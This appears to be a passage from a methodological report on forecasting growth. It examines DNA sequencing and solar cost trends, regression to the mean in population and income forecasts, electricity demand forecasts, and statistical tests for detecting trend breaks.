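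Lafond and colleagues also gave Wright's law a considerable advantage in their hindcasts on 51 technologies by supplying the exact future production, which no real forecaster knows. Its errors were still only slightly smaller than those of the constant-rate forecasts, and in the vast majority of cases the two methods missed in the same direction by a similar amount. Most of the unexpected changes in cost apparently came from something other than the volume of production. Lafond and colleagues mention an earlier study by Alberth (2008) that found Wright's law vastly superior, but Alberth measured how far ahead a forecast looked in doublings of production, while they used calendar years.

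Wright's law and a constant-rate projection give different forecasts when production growth changes. In Lafond and colleagues' data, the natural log of cumulative solar module production rose by 0.318 a year and the experience exponent ω was −0.38, so costs fell by about 11% a year. If production growth halved, Wright's law would imply a fall of about 6% a year. A forecast that kept the 11% rate would then underestimate cost by a factor of 1.8 after ten years.

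This assumes that production drives cost, which nobody has established. Lower prices may raise demand, so causation may run partly the other way. Lafond and colleagues also cite work by Magee and others on fields where costs fell exponentially even though experience, measured by patents, did not grow exponentially.

### Technologies whose rate changed

DNA sequencing is the clearest recorded case of a break in a technology's cost trend, and the trend broke twice. From 2001, the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) tracked costs at the sequencing centres it funded. Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand reproduce the figures in *Technological Change Driving Scientific Questions*, and the rates below are calculated from the first and last values of each period.

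| Period | Cost per genome at start | Cost per genome at end | Fall per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95.3 million | $7.15 million | 35% | 20 months |
| October 2007 to October 2011 | $7.15 million | $7,743 | 82% | 5 months |
| October 2011 to May 2022 | $7,743 | $525 | 22% | 33 months |

The break at the start of 2008 occurred because the centres switched from Sanger sequencing, the older chemistry, to "second-generation" machines. NHGRI also changed how it calculated the cost of a genome, as Wetterstrand and LoTempio describe in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*. Since 2008 it has assumed that the laboratory already has a reference genome to compare against, which makes the job easier, but also that most of the new machines have to read each stretch of DNA 30 times, up from 6, which makes it more expensive. These changes in calculation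 are too small to explain much of the 900-fold fall.

A forecaster in October 2007 who assumed the cost would keep falling at the rate of the previous six years would have predicted about $1.3 million for October 2011. The actual cost was $7,743, so the forecast was 168 times too high.

Four years later, Quackenbush (2011) made the opposite error in a July blog post, calling the fall in cost "as close to consistent as one could imagine" and projecting that cost would keep falling by one-third each quarter. This gave $1,143 by October 2012 and $94 by April 2014, but NHGRI recorded $6,618 and $4,920. The log errors are +0.76 and +1.72, so after less than three years the recorded cost was 52 times the forecast.

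Continuing the 2007–2011 rate for a full decade would have given a forecast of about 0.03 cents per genome in October 2021. The actual cost was about $550, or about 1.8 million times the forecast.

The last period also includes a one-time drop in cost, from $4,211 in April 2015 to $1,363 in July 2015, as the centres brought in a new high-throughput machine, the Illumina X Ten. Costs fell by about 16% a year from October 2011 until the drop, and by about 13% a year after it. The 22% average for the whole period is higher than either rate because it includes the drop.

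The random-walk formula's forecast intervals can miss these breaks. Farmer and Lafond's version, using five yearly changes and a carry-over of 0.63, gives a 95% interval of roughly $190,000 to $8.5 million for October 2011 when the forecast is made in October 2007. The actual cost was about 1/25 of the lower bound.

Applied in October 2011, the same method gives a ten-year interval that contains the outcome, but only because its estimation window includes the 95% fall of 2007–2008. That one year raises the estimated volatility so much that the interval runs from far less than a cent to about $1.7 million. This interval, made before the second break, is too wide to be useful, while the one made before the first break was much too narrow.

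The decline in solar module costs slowed more gently. Farmer and Lafond report that a watt of capacity cost about $1,910 in 1956, in 2013 dollars, and $0.82 in 2013, and that the cost fell about 10% a year after 1980. Those figures imply that it was around $25 in 1980 and had fallen 16% or 17% a year until then. A forecaster in 1980 who continued the earlier rate would have expected about 6 cents a watt in 2013, roughly a thirteenth of the actual cost. The earlier rate is only approximate because it depends on the single 1956 price, which predates the first solar-powered satellite.

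Some cost trends reverse. Farmer and Lafond cite work by McNerney and colleagues showing that the cost of building coal-fired power plants fell until about 1980 and then began to rise.

### Are breaks rare enough to ignore?

Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that their data contain several clear breaks, but argue that breaks are "not so large and so common" as to prevent forecasting. They did not model the breaks, but their hindcast errors include any that the breaks caused.

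Two of Farmer and Lafond's results support constant-rate forecasts. If growth rates drifted, squared errors would grow roughly with the cube of the forecast horizon, but the observed errors followed the constant-rate formula. Drift would also make long estimation windows do worse than short ones, but errors kept shrinking as Farmer and Lafond lengthened the window from 4 yearly changes to 16. Results were similar for windows of up to 35, for which only five technologies had enough data.

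However, the total of 8,212 hindcasts overstates the amount of evidence. Farmer and Lafond's table gives the length of each series, and the number of hindcasts a series supplies rises roughly with the square of that length. American milk, with 79 years of data and costs that fell by 2% a year, supplies 1,270 of the 6,391 hindcasts up to 20 years ahead. DNA sequencing supplies 28, none more than seven years ahead. Farmer and Lafond found that weighting every technology equally leaves the results qualitatively unchanged, but this does not make up for the lack of data in the short series.

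With a window of five changes, a ten-year hindcast needs at least 16 years of data, and only 26 of the 53 technologies have that much. Only nine have enough for a 20-year hindcast. The test of window length is even weaker at long range, because only six series are long enough for a ten-year hindcast with a window of 16 changes: transistors, DRAM, solar modules, milk, aluminium and magnesium. These six may be steadier than the series that are too short to include.

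The sample also draws mostly on a narrow range of industries and years. About three-quarters of the 53 technologies are industrial chemicals or metals, and many of the chemical series end by 1972 because they come from a Boston Consulting Group book published that year. Those series therefore exclude any break in trend caused by the 1973 oil shock, which raised the cost of petrochemical raw materials.

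Dropping the 13 technologies without significant improvement probably matters more. They include crude oil, petrol, maize and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose by 0.13 a year in natural logs. Farmer and Lafond tested for significant improvement over each technology's whole record, which a forecaster working at the time could not have seen. A technology whose costs fell for ten years and then climbed back would probably fail the test and be dropped, removing some of the worst overforecasts of progress. The mild overforecasting they found beyond 11 years could therefore be an underestimate. They checked how sensitive their results were by randomly removing half of the 53 remaining technologies, but this does not test the effect of excluding the other 13.

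The fitted carry-over may also mask some lasting changes in growth rates, because raising θ from 0.25 to 0.63 would account for part of the extra forecast error they cause. Farmer and Lafond concede that they cannot tell whether their model is correctly specified. Lafond and colleagues found that the best-fitting carry-over varied with the length of the window and the forecast horizon, which they took as a sign that the process was not entirely stable or that the model was wrong.

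On balance, the claim is reasonable for a large group of technologies but weak for any one of them. Someone who makes constant-rate forecasts for fifty industrial products can expect errors of about the size the adjusted formula gives. For a single technology that is improving quickly, the typical ten-year error under the same formula is nearly a factor of ten, and a break like the one in 2008 can still put the outcome far outside the formula's range.

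Computing raises a different problem because its rate of improvement may have been rising all along. This makes little difference to forecasts over a few years. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* describes a test in which Zhang and colleagues fitted Moore's law to processor transistor counts from 1970 to 2014, and every count from 2014 to 2018 fell within the forecast range.

Partly for this reason, Nagy and colleagues suspect that the constant rate may do significantly worse than Wright's law over longer spans. They could not check this because none of their 62 series covers more than 39 years. A slowly rising rate would make long forecasts underestimate progress, but Farmer and Lafond found the opposite beyond 11 years.

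## Why fast growth is usually overforecast: population, income and electricity

Forecasts of technology costs showed little overall bias up to about a decade ahead. Records for population, national income and electricity demand go back further, and forecasts for the fastest growers have tended to be too high. Part of the reason is selection. People mostly project growth trends for towns and economies that have been growing remarkably fast, and such growth is usually due partly to luck.

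### Regression to the mean

A place's growth over a decade reflects both its lasting features and passing conditions such as an oil find, a housing boom or a run of good harvests. The fastest-growing places in any decade tend to have had unusually favourable passing conditions. In the next decade their lasting features remain, but their passing conditions are, on average, no better than those of other places, so their growth falls back towards the group average. This regression to the mean happens even if the underlying process has not changed.

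Suppose 50 countries have a lasting growth rate of 1% a year and another 50 have a rate of 3%. In each decade, luck adds one percentage point to the growth rate of half the countries in each group and subtracts one point from the rate of the other half. In the first decade, 25 countries therefore grow at 4% a year, 50 at 2% and 25 not at all.

The 25 fastest-growing countries all have a lasting growth rate of 3%, but good luck raised their growth to 4%. In the next decade, half of them are lucky again and grow at 4%, while the rest grow at 2%, so they average 3%. Extending the 4% rate for all of them gives forecasts that are, on average, about 10% too high after ten years. The 25 countries that did not grow average 1% in the next decade, so extending their zero growth rate gives forecasts that are about 10% too low.

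The correction is to shrink each past growth rate towards the group's mean:

forecast rate = group mean + k × (past rate − group mean)

k = variance of lasting rates / (variance of lasting rates + variance of luck)

In the example both variances are 1, so k is 0.5 and the forecast for a country that grew at 4% is 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 3%. A k of 1 gives an ordinary log-linear projection, and a k of 0 gives a forecast that doesn't depend on the country's past growth. Luck can't be observed directly, but a forecaster can estimate k from past records. If growth rates are about equally spread out in both decades, k equals the correlation between growth in one decade and growth in the next.

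Saturation also slows fast growth. Sales of refrigerators level off once nearly every home has one, and a city may run out of land. Saturation depends on the level a quantity has reached, while regression to the mean depends on how unusual its growth rate is. Of the two, only regression to the mean is also a reason to expect slow growers to speed up.

### American counties and states

Rayer (2008), in *Population Forecast Errors*, used the censuses of 1900 to 2000 to make hindcasts for the 2,482 American counties (79% of the total) whose boundaries had not changed much. His exponential method projects a log-linear trend through two censuses. The linear method adds the same number of people each decade, and the share-of-growth method gives each county the same share of national population growth as before.

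Smith and Sincich (1992), in *Evaluating the forecast accuracy and bias of alternative population projections for states*, tested the same methods on states, with forecasts starting between 1955 and 1980. The table gives the average size of the error as a percentage of the actual population. The figure in brackets is the average error with its sign, where a plus means an overforecast. (For log error, an overforecast has a minus sign.)

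| Forecasts | Exponential | Linear | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counties, 10 years ahead | 11.7 (+2.1) | 10.5 (−1.6) | 10.9 (−1.4) |
| Counties, 20 years ahead | 27.2 (+10.0) | 19.7 (−3.2) | 21.1 (−2.7) |
| States, 10 years ahead | 7.0 (+2.4) | 6.0 (−0.5) | 6.0 (+0.2) |
| States, 20 years ahead | 16.2 (+7.8) | 11.3 (−1.9) | 11.7 (+0.4) |

The choice of method makes little difference over ten years, but over twenty the exponential method has the largest errors and a clear upward bias. The evidence from states is limited, because the 20-year figures use only three starting years, and Smith and Sincich found that the exponential method's larger errors were never statistically significant. They did not split their results by past growth, although they believed the upward bias came from places that had been growing rapidly.

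The county data confirm this. Rayer grouped the 20-year forecasts by how fast each county had grown over the previous 20 years:

| Past growth per decade | Exponential | Linear | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below −15% | 29.0 (−27.2) | 49.1 (−48.9) | 56.6 (−56.6) |
| −15% to −5% | 15.9 (−9.3) | 18.3 (−13.6) | 20.6 (−17.0) |
| −5% to 5% | 14.2 (−1.7) | 14.2 (−2.0) | 14.3 (−2.1) |
| 5% to 15% | 18.2 (+5.2) | 17.3 (+2.2) | 17.9 (+4.3) |
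| 15% to 30% | 26.6 (+16.2) | 20.9 (+4.4) | 22.4 (+8.0) |
| Above 30% | 107.8 (+98.7) | 30.6 (+5.1) | 32.8 (+10.6) |

For all three methods, the bias rises steadily from the top of the table to the bottom. Shrinking counties ended up with more people than forecast and growing counties with fewer, as regression to the mean implies. Saturation could explain why forecasts for growing counties were too high, but not why those for shrinking counties were too low. The pattern was similar for forecasts 10 and 30 years ahead.

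The last row covers counties that had grown by more than 30% a decade, or about 2.7% a year. On average, the exponential forecasts for these counties were nearly double the actual population. A few very large errors inflate that average. In *Assessing the Accuracy of Trend Extrapolation Methods for Population Projections*, Rayer (2004) used medians instead, which extreme cases barely affect. For all counties together, the median error 20 years ahead was −0.4% for the exponential method and −4.3% for the linear method. When he grouped the counties by past growth, the median errors of the exponential method also rose step by step from the slowest-growing group to the fastest.

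Projecting every county at a constant growth rate produces almost no typical bias, because overforecasts for growing counties offset underforecasts for shrinking ones. The forecasts are usually too high if the method is applied only to booming counties.

The linear method does better for booming counties because adding the same number of people each decade means a falling growth rate. If a county has grown by 40% a decade for 20 years and now has 100,000 people, the exponential forecast for 20 years ahead is 196,000. The linear forecast is 149,000, which implies growth of about 24% in the first decade and 20% in the second. This is a crude form of shrinkage, since it moves high growth rates toward the mean. For declining counties, the linear method moves the rate further from the mean, because losing the same number of people each decade means losing a growing percentage. It underforecast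 the fastest-declining counties by 49% on average, compared with 27% for the exponential method.

The largest errors came from short estimation windows. Rayer found that exponential forecasts 30 years ahead had an average error of 4,489% with a 10-year window, compared with 58% with a 20-year window. A single boom decade can produce an extreme growth rate, which few counties sustain for two decades.

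A forecaster who has just underestimated a boom is especially likely to forecast too high next time. Tayman, Smith and Rayer (2011), in *Evaluating Population Forecast Accuracy*, explain this with the example of a county that grows unusually fast in the 1950s. A forecast made in 1950 is too low. The next forecast includes the boom in its estimation window, so it projects rapid growth for the 1960s and is too high. In the county data, an error in one direction did tend to be followed by an error in the other. This was only a tendency, though, and in Tayman and colleagues' simplest regressions, past growth explained little of the variation in error between counties.

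The number of counties also makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because counties share the same national booms and slumps. Apart from methods with a built-in bias, every method Rayer tried on different lengths of past data gave ten-year forecasts that were, on average, too low when made in 1970 and 1990 and too high when made in 1980. The starting year affected the average bias far more than the length of the forecast did.

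### Did official forecasters do better?

Knowing about births, deaths and migration might help a forecaster foresee a slowdown in growth. In *The Accuracy of State Population Projections*, Stoto and Schrier compared constant-rate projections for 48 states with the Census Bureau's projections, which follow each age group separately. They measured error as the projected annual growth rate minus the actual one.

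Ten-year projections made between 1955 and 1975 had a typical error of 0.91 percentage points a year when they assumed a constant growth rate, and 0.86 points when they came from the Census Bureau. For five-year projections the errors were 1.03 and 0.90 points, and two very poor projections for Nevada caused much of that gap. A more elaborate economic model from the Commerce Department was far less accurate than either, with a typical five-year error of 1.80 points, compared with 0.82 for constant-rate projections from the same starting years.

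The errors in the growth rate were almost as large over ten years as over five. If they had come only from independent yearly shocks, averaging over ten years instead of five would have cut them by about 30%. They fell by only 12% for the constant-rate projections and 4% for the Census Bureau's. Most of the error therefore seems to have come from growth rates that stayed wrong for years. Such errors compound, so an error of 0.9 percentage points a year makes a forecast about 9% wrong after ten years and 20% wrong after twenty.

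Official projections probably did little better because they relied on much the same information. Smith and Sincich point out that birth, death and migration rates are as hard to forecast as total population, and that demographers also extrapolate them from recent trends. Stoto and Schrier found that both kinds of projection tended to have larger errors in faster-growing regions. Across nine regions, the correlation between average growth and typical error was 0.83 for constant-rate projections and 0.75 for the Census Bureau's. They estimate that the typical error is 0.68 percentage points when the Bureau projects growth of 1% a year and 1.43 points when it projects 3%.

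### National income

Countries regress more strongly than one might expect, given how much their institutions, geography and culture differ. Pritchett and Summers (2014), in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, calculated growth in income per person for each decade since 1950, using the Penn World Table, a standard set of national accounts. They then compared each decade with the next:

| Decades compared | Countries | Correlation | Estimated k |
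|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s and 1960s | 66 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| 1960s and 1970s | 108 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| 1970s and 1980s | 142 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| 1980s and 1990s | 142 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| 1990s and 2000s | 142 | 0.24 | 0.21 |

Growth in one decade accounts for only 6% to 13% of the variation in growth in the next. With a gap of two decades, the correlation is 0.15 in one comparison and about zero in the other. Historically, growth has averaged about 2% a year, with a standard deviation of 2 points. If a country has been growing at 8% a year and k, the share of its above-average growth expected to continue, is 0.3, the forecast is 2 + 0.3 × 6 = 3.8% a year. After ten years, a projection at 8% would be about 49% higher than one at 3.8%.

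Constant rates work well for countries whose growth is already near the mean. Denmark's income per person grew by 1.9% a year before the First World War, and Pritchett and Summers show that extending this rate for 94 years gives a figure for 2010 within about 1% of the real one. Shrinking the rate toward the mean would hardly have changed that forecast.

Fast growth has often ended abruptly. Pritchett and Summers list 28 episodes in which income per person grew by more than 6% a year. Their median length was nine years. Seven were still under way when the data ended, two gave way to even faster growth (South Korea in 1982 and China in 1991), and the other 19 ended in a slowdown. Median growth in the following period was 2.1%, almost exactly the world average. Brazil, just short of the 6% threshold, grew by 5.2% a year from 1967 to 1980 and then barely grew for 22 years.

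The method exaggerates how short and sudden these episodes were. It identifies breaks after the fact, leaves out small changes in growth and allows no episode shorter than eight years, so the median of nine years is close to the minimum. It also describes gradual slowdowns poorly. The correlations between decades are better evidence for forecasting because they do not depend on dating the breaks.

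Pritchett and Summers also tested whether growth slows because countries reach a certain income, as in the "middle-income trap", the idea that countries stall once they are no longer poor. They estimated that a country with China's 2011 income but an average growth rate had a 4.5% chance of being at or near a slowdown in a given year. Raising its income to the riskiest level, about $20,000 a head, increased the chance to 5.7%, while raising its growth rate to China's increased it to 14.4%. The increase from faster growth was about eight times as large, which suggests that slowdowns reflect regression to the mean more than saturation.

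Below-average growth regressed to the mean almost completely within a decade, while above-average growth regressed only partly. Separate estimates of k averaged 0.44 for countries growing faster than the mean and 0.07 for slower ones.

### The test case of China and India

In 2013, many forecasters expected China and India to keep growing rapidly. The OECD projected that income per person would grow 6.6% a year in China and 6.7% in India up to 2030. Pritchett and Summers objected that growth would probably slow substantially, mainly because "that is what rapid growth does".

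They compared an extension of each country's growth in the 2000s with a regression forecast, which shrinks the rate and also allows for poorer countries growing faster:

| | China, extended | China, regression | India, extended | India, regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth per person, 2013–2023 | 9.7% | 5.0% | 6.0% | 4.2% |
| Yearly growth per person, 2023–2033 | 9.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% | 3.9% |
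| GDP in 2033 | $60.0 trillion | $21.1 trillion | $6.8 trillion | $4.7 trillion |

If the regression forecasts are right, extending each country's old growth rate for twenty years overestimates China's economy by a factor of 2.8 and India's by a factor of 1.4.

In the first of those two decades, from 2013 to 2023, income per person grew by roughly 5.5% a year in China and 5% in India, according to official national accounts. Extending the old rates would have overforecast Chinese income by nearly 50% and Indian income by about 10%. The regression forecasts were too low by about 5% and 7%, respectively. The decade included a pandemic that nobody had allowed for.

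China has so far slowed fairly gradually, without the sudden stop that Pritchett and Summers thought was a real possibility, though not the most likely outcome. The International Monetary Fund's forecast of 6.5% a year for 2014–2018, which they considered too close to past growth, was about right. Another of their regressions gave 3.9% a year for China over the full twenty years, which would require growth to average only about 2.3% from 2023 to 2033.

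If the world mean is 2%, China's actual growth corresponds to a k of about 0.45 and India's to about 0.75, both above the usual estimate of 0.2 to 0.4. Two countries are too few to determine k, but China's value is very close to the 0.44 that Pritchett and Summers found for fast growers.

### Electricity

American electricity demand grew by about 7% a year for decades before 1973, doubling roughly every ten years, and utilities planned their power stations accordingly. In 1974 they expected peak summer demand to grow by about 7.5% a year over the next decade, according to forecasts combined by NERC, the industry's reliability council. It grew by about 2.5% a year, so the forecast for 1984 was about 60% too high.

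The utilities lowered their forecasts year after year, but for most of the decade each new forecast was still too high. By 1984 they too expected growth of about 2.5%. The episode became known as the "NERC fan" because the successive forecasts, drawn on one chart, spread out below one another like the ribs of a fan. Meanwhile, utilities cancelled dozens of nuclear plants that they no longer needed.

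Regression to the mean explains only part of this. The old growth rate had lasted far too long to be due to chance, and a forecaster using the industry's own history would have had little reason to forecast a lower one. The oil shock, rising electricity prices and a weaker economy broke the trend. The utilities were slow to accept that the change was lasting, so they kept overforecasting, though by less each time.

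A slowdown can also be temporary, as with electricity use by data centres. In 2007 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that American data centres used about 61 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) in 2006, twice as much as in 2000. It expected their use to pass 100 TWh by 2011 if current trends continued. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory later estimated that they used only about 70 TWh in 2014, whereas doubling every six years would have taken the figure to about 154 TWh. Computing continued to expand, but operators ran more work on each server and moved work to more efficient buildings.

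Growth then resumed. The International Energy Agency puts worldwide consumption at 415 TWh in 2024 and 485 TWh in 2025, a rise of 17% in one year. A forecast that extended the flat years would have been far too low. Extending the 17% growth gives about 2,300 TWh in 2035, which may be too high, while half that growth rate on the log scale gives about 1,060 TWh. One year's growth is a very weak basis for choosing between these two forecasts.

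### How far this applies to fast-moving technologies

Regression to the mean requires only that measured growth includes some luck and that people pick out the fastest cases. Both are true of technologies. Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts showed no bias, but they pooled fast and slow technologies, so the fastest could still have been overforecast. Rayer's county forecasts also had almost no typical bias when pooled, even though the fastest-growing counties were heavily overforecast.

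The amount of shrinkage does not carry over as easily from countries to technologies. Countries have a low k because their lasting growth rates are fairly similar, and luck accounts for most of the difference between them in any decade. Lasting rates differ much more among technologies. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the gap between the rates for milk and transistors is too large and too persistent to explain by luck. A fast-improving technology should therefore usually keep more of its past rate than a fast-growing country does.

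The length of the record still matters. Computer memory has a typical yearly shock of 0.38 in natural logs, so chance adds a variance of 0.38²/m to the average of m yearly changes. Suppose the lasting rates of comparable technologies have a standard deviation of 0.15. Then k is 0.44 with five yearly changes and 0.71 with sixteen. If such technologies improve by 0.15 a year on average and memory has been improving by 0.45, the shrunken rate is 0.28 with five changes and 0.36 with sixteen. Over ten years, extending the full 0.45 gives a price below the shrunken forecast by a factor of 5.4 with five changes and 2.4 with sixteen. The calculation assumes independent shocks, and carry-over from one year to the next would require more shrinkage.

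Choosing the group is a harder problem. The choice makes little difference for countries, since lowering the world mean from 2% to 1% lowers a ten-year forecast by about 7% when k is 0.3. It matters more for a quantity that has been growing 4x a year, with a k of 0.5. The shrunken forecast is 2.8x a year if similar quantities grow 2x a year on average, and 2.4x if they grow 1.4x. After ten years, those two forecasts differ by a factor of nearly six, and there may be too few similar quantities to tell which mean is right.

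The older records also contain little evidence about limits. A quantity growing 3% a year takes more than 230 years to increase a thousandfold, while one that quadruples every year takes five. A fast technology can therefore run short of money, materials or customers within the period of a single forecast, which seldom happens to a county or a national economy. Progress can also speed up when a trend breaks, as it did in DNA sequencing after 2007. The population and income studies are a good reason to lower an exceptional growth rate, but the size of the reduction should come from evidence on the technology itself.

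## Detecting a change in the growth rate

When a fast-growing quantity falls below its trend line for several readings, a forecaster has to decide whether growth has slowed for good or the readings are just noise. Statistical tests for this differ mainly in how much the forecaster must already know about the number and dates of trend breaks. All of them need a fair amount of data from after the break. By the time the evidence is clear, a forecast at the old rate can be wrong by a factor of four or more.

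### A break at a known date

The Chow test is for a forecaster who already has a date in mind, such as the year a new production method came into use. The forecaster fits one line to all the log data, then fits separate lines to the data before and after that date. Two lines nearly always fit better than one, so the test compares the improvement with what chance would produce:

F = [(SSR₀ − SSR₁)/q] / [SSR₁/(T − 2q)]

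SSR₀ is the sum of squared deviations from the single line, and SSR₁ is the same sum for the two lines. T is the number of data points, and q is the number of coefficients that may change, which is two if both the level and the slope may change. A large F is evidence of a break.

Suppose we add noise to the invented series whose growth rate halves after year 4, so that the points lie alternately 0.1 above and 0.1 below their true values. Splitting the line after year 4 reduces the sum of squared deviations from 0.150 to 0.080, so F is 2.2. With nine points, F must exceed 5.8 to be significant at the 5% level, and a value of 2.2 or more would occur about one time in five without any break. The test therefore misses the halving of the growth rate even when the forecaster specifies the correct date.

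If only a few points follow the date, the forecaster can use the Chow forecast test, described in lecture slides from the University of Washington. The forecaster extends a line fitted to the earlier points and checks whether the forecast errors are larger than noise and uncertainty about the line would produce. A significant result could come from a level shift as easily as from a change in slope.

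Boldea and Hall (2025) caution in *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics* that a significant result from a test for a change at a chosen date may reflect a change at some other date. For example, a forecaster who tests for a break in 2020 because of the pandemic could get a significant result from a break in 2018.

### A break at an unknown date

The Quandt–Andrews test, or sup-F test, calculates the Chow statistic for every permitted date and returns the largest value, along with its date. Richard Quandt proposed the approach in 1960, but according to MIT lecture notes by Mikusheva, nobody knew how the maximum behaves in large samples until Donald Andrews worked it out in 1993.

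The largest of many F values is likely to be high even if growth never changed, so it needs a higher critical value than a single F value does. *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 2003) gives critical values for a 5% false-positive rate. They apply to F multiplied by the number of coefficients that may change.

| Dates searched | One coefficient | Two coefficients |
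|---|---|---|
| One fixed date | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| Middle 70% of the data | 8.7 | 11.7 |
| Middle 90% of the data | 9.7 | 12.8 |

A forecaster who looks at a chart, picks the point where it seems to bend and runs a Chow test there has also searched many dates, so the ordinary critical value is wrong here too. Percival and Rothrock (2003), in *"Eyeballing" Trends in Climate Time Series*, measured the effect of a similar search. They simulated 177-year series of pure noise and tested each for a trend over the last 10 years, the last 11, and so on up to 50. Each test had a nominal false-positive rate of 5%, but at least one was significant in 38% of the simulations. To bring the overall rate down to 5%, they had to run each test at the 0.4% level.

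Weak autocorrelation made false trends more common. With a correlation of 0.2 between neighbouring years, Percival and Rothrock found a false trend 59% of the time. A standard check for autocorrelation also missed a correlation of that size in 59% of the simulations, so a forecaster would often not know there was a problem.

Andrews' critical values also assume that the explanatory variables behave the same way throughout the data, but the calendar date rises steadily. If shocks accumulate, the forecaster can instead test the yearly changes in the logarithm, whose average is the growth rate. Another solution is a bootstrap, which Boldea and Hall recommend in all cases. In the simplest version, the forecaster fits a single line, randomly flips the signs of the deviations from it, and adds them back to the line to create an artificial series without a break. Repeating this 400 or 1,000 times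 and calculating the largest F each time shows how high it gets by chance. Flipping the signs at random destroys any autocorrelation, so this version is reliable only if the deviations are not correlated with each other.

Tests for a break usually search only the middle 70% of the data. With ten years of quarterly data, this leaves out the last six quarters, which are often the ones of most interest. Some tests search right up to the end, but *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (Casini and Perron, 2018) reports that these usually perform poorly in finite samples.

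### Several breaks

The growth rate can also change more than once. American data-centre electricity use, for example, grew, stalled and then grew again. A test for a single break can miss this pattern because the growth rates before and after the stall are similar and no single split of the data fits well.

The Bai–Perron method estimates the number of breaks and their dates. The forecaster sets a maximum number of breaks, often five, and a minimum length for each segment, usually 15% of the data. For each number of breaks, an algorithm finds the dates that minimise the sum of squared deviations. The forecaster first tests no breaks against one or more, then one against two, and continues until an extra break no longer improves the fit significantly. Each test adds a chance of a false positive, so Boldea and Hall suggest a 1% level for each of five tests, which keeps the overall rate at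 or below 5%.

Casini and Perron warn that the sequence can stop too early. They recommend starting with a "double maximum" test, which compares no breaks with any number up to the maximum, and counting the breaks only if that test finds some. They also cite a result by Yang that finding breaks one at a time is unreliable for linear trends, so the forecaster should estimate all the dates together. With short series, the minimum segment length is the main limitation. In a series of forty quarterly points, a segment can be as short as six points, and a slope estimated from six noisy points is very uncertain.

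### Choosing a model with the BIC

Instead of testing for a break, a forecaster can compare a straight line with a bent one and choose the better model. Segmented regression fits two lines that meet at the break, and it estimates the date along with the slopes. The bent line always fits at least as well, so the comparison needs a penalty for the extra coefficients. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) provides one:

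BIC = n ln(SSR/n) + p ln n

Here n is the number of data points and p is the number of estimated quantities. The model with the lower BIC is preferred.

For the noisy nine-point series, the straight line has two coefficients and a BIC of −32.5. The bent line has three coefficients and a break date, so p = 4, and its BIC is −33.0. The lower BIC favors the bent line, but the difference of 0.5 is negligible.

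The result depends on how heavily the forecaster penalizes the break date. Searching for a date gives the model many chances to fit noise, so a date should arguably carry a larger penalty than an ordinary coefficient. According to Boldea and Hall, Kurozumi and Tuvaandorj derived a penalty for each break date that is three times the penalty for a coefficient. With that penalty, the BIC of the bent line rises to −28.6, which is clearly worse than the straight line's. Kurozumi and Tuvaandorj assumed a somewhat different kind of regression, so the factor of three is only a guide for trend lines.

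Boldea and Hall also cite simulations with autocorrelated errors in which the heavier penalty worked better than a sequence of tests. Software often reports the ordinary BIC, so a forecaster who finds that it favours a break by a small margin should check whether the heavier penalty still does.

### Monitoring new data

The methods described so far apply to a completed dataset. If a forecaster repeats one of them every quarter at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm grows with each test. Monitoring methods are designed for data that arrive one reading at a time.

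CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up deviations from the old trend line. The forecaster divides each new deviation by the usual scatter to get z, and then updates the sum:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

The allowance k, often 0.5, keeps ordinary noise from accumulating in S, and the test signals a change when S exceeds a threshold such as 4. This sum detects faster growth, and a second sum with the sign of z reversed detects slower growth.

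Suppose readings arrive quarterly with noise of 0.3 orders of magnitude, and growth speeds up by 0.2 orders of magnitude a year. The series moves another 0.05 away from the old line each quarter, so z averages 1/6 in the first quarter, 2/6 in the second, and so on. The sum starts to build in the fourth quarter and passes 4 in the tenth. Noise can make the alarm come earlier or later.

A level shift also sets off the alarm, and so does an inaccurate estimate of the old slope, since the line then drifts away from the data even without a break. Casini and Perron report that tests which do not model the break explicitly, such as CUSUM tests on a completed dataset, can become less likely to detect a break as it gets larger. A large break can inflate the estimated noise, which makes the deviations look ordinary. When monitoring new data, the forecaster can avoid this by estimating the noise only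 from data before monitoring began.

Bayesian online change-point detection produces probabilities, whereas CUSUM raises an alarm. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, track the "run length", the number of readings since the last break. With each new reading, the run length either grows by one or drops to zero. The method assigns a probability to every possible run length and raises the probability of those that predicted the new reading well. It can also average the forecasts from all the run lengths, as *Active multi-fidelity Bayesian online changepoint detection* (2021) describes, so the forecaster does not have to choose one break date.

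The forecaster has to specify in advance how likely a break is at each step. Suppose this probability is 1 in 40, which is one break every ten years on average in quarterly data, and that readings would scatter three times as widely under a new trend as under the old one. A reading two standard deviations from the old line then raises the probability of a break only to about 5%, while a reading four standard deviations away raises it to 91%. If the prior probability were 1 in 200, the reading four standard deviations away would raise it to 67%.

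A single extreme reading may also be an error in the data. *Monitoring Deforestation Using Multivariate Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection with Outliers* (2021) extends the method to allow for outliers. Without this extension, it is safer to wait for the next few readings before treating a high changepoint probability as a trend break.

### Trend breaks and accumulated shocks

All of these methods need an assumption about how long shocks last, and a trend break can make shocks look longer-lasting than they are. Fitting a single line to a series with a break leaves long runs of deviations on the same side of the line. A standard test for a random walk checks whether the series returns to its line after a deviation, and this series returns so slowly that its deviations look like accumulated shocks.

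This explains Perron's result that a longer series does not help the standard tests, since more data only make those runs longer. He instead allowed a one-time change in level or slope under both hypotheses, so that the test compares a random walk with a break to a trend line with a break. With this test, he concluded that the 1929 crash and the 1973 oil shock were the only shocks with lasting effects in the data he examined.

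However, Perron knew the history when he chose those two dates. *Recursive and Sequential Tests of the Unit Root and Trend Break Hypotheses* says his evidence on post-war American output depends on a trend shift at the first oil shock. Searching over all dates would require higher critical values, so a random walk would be harder to reject.

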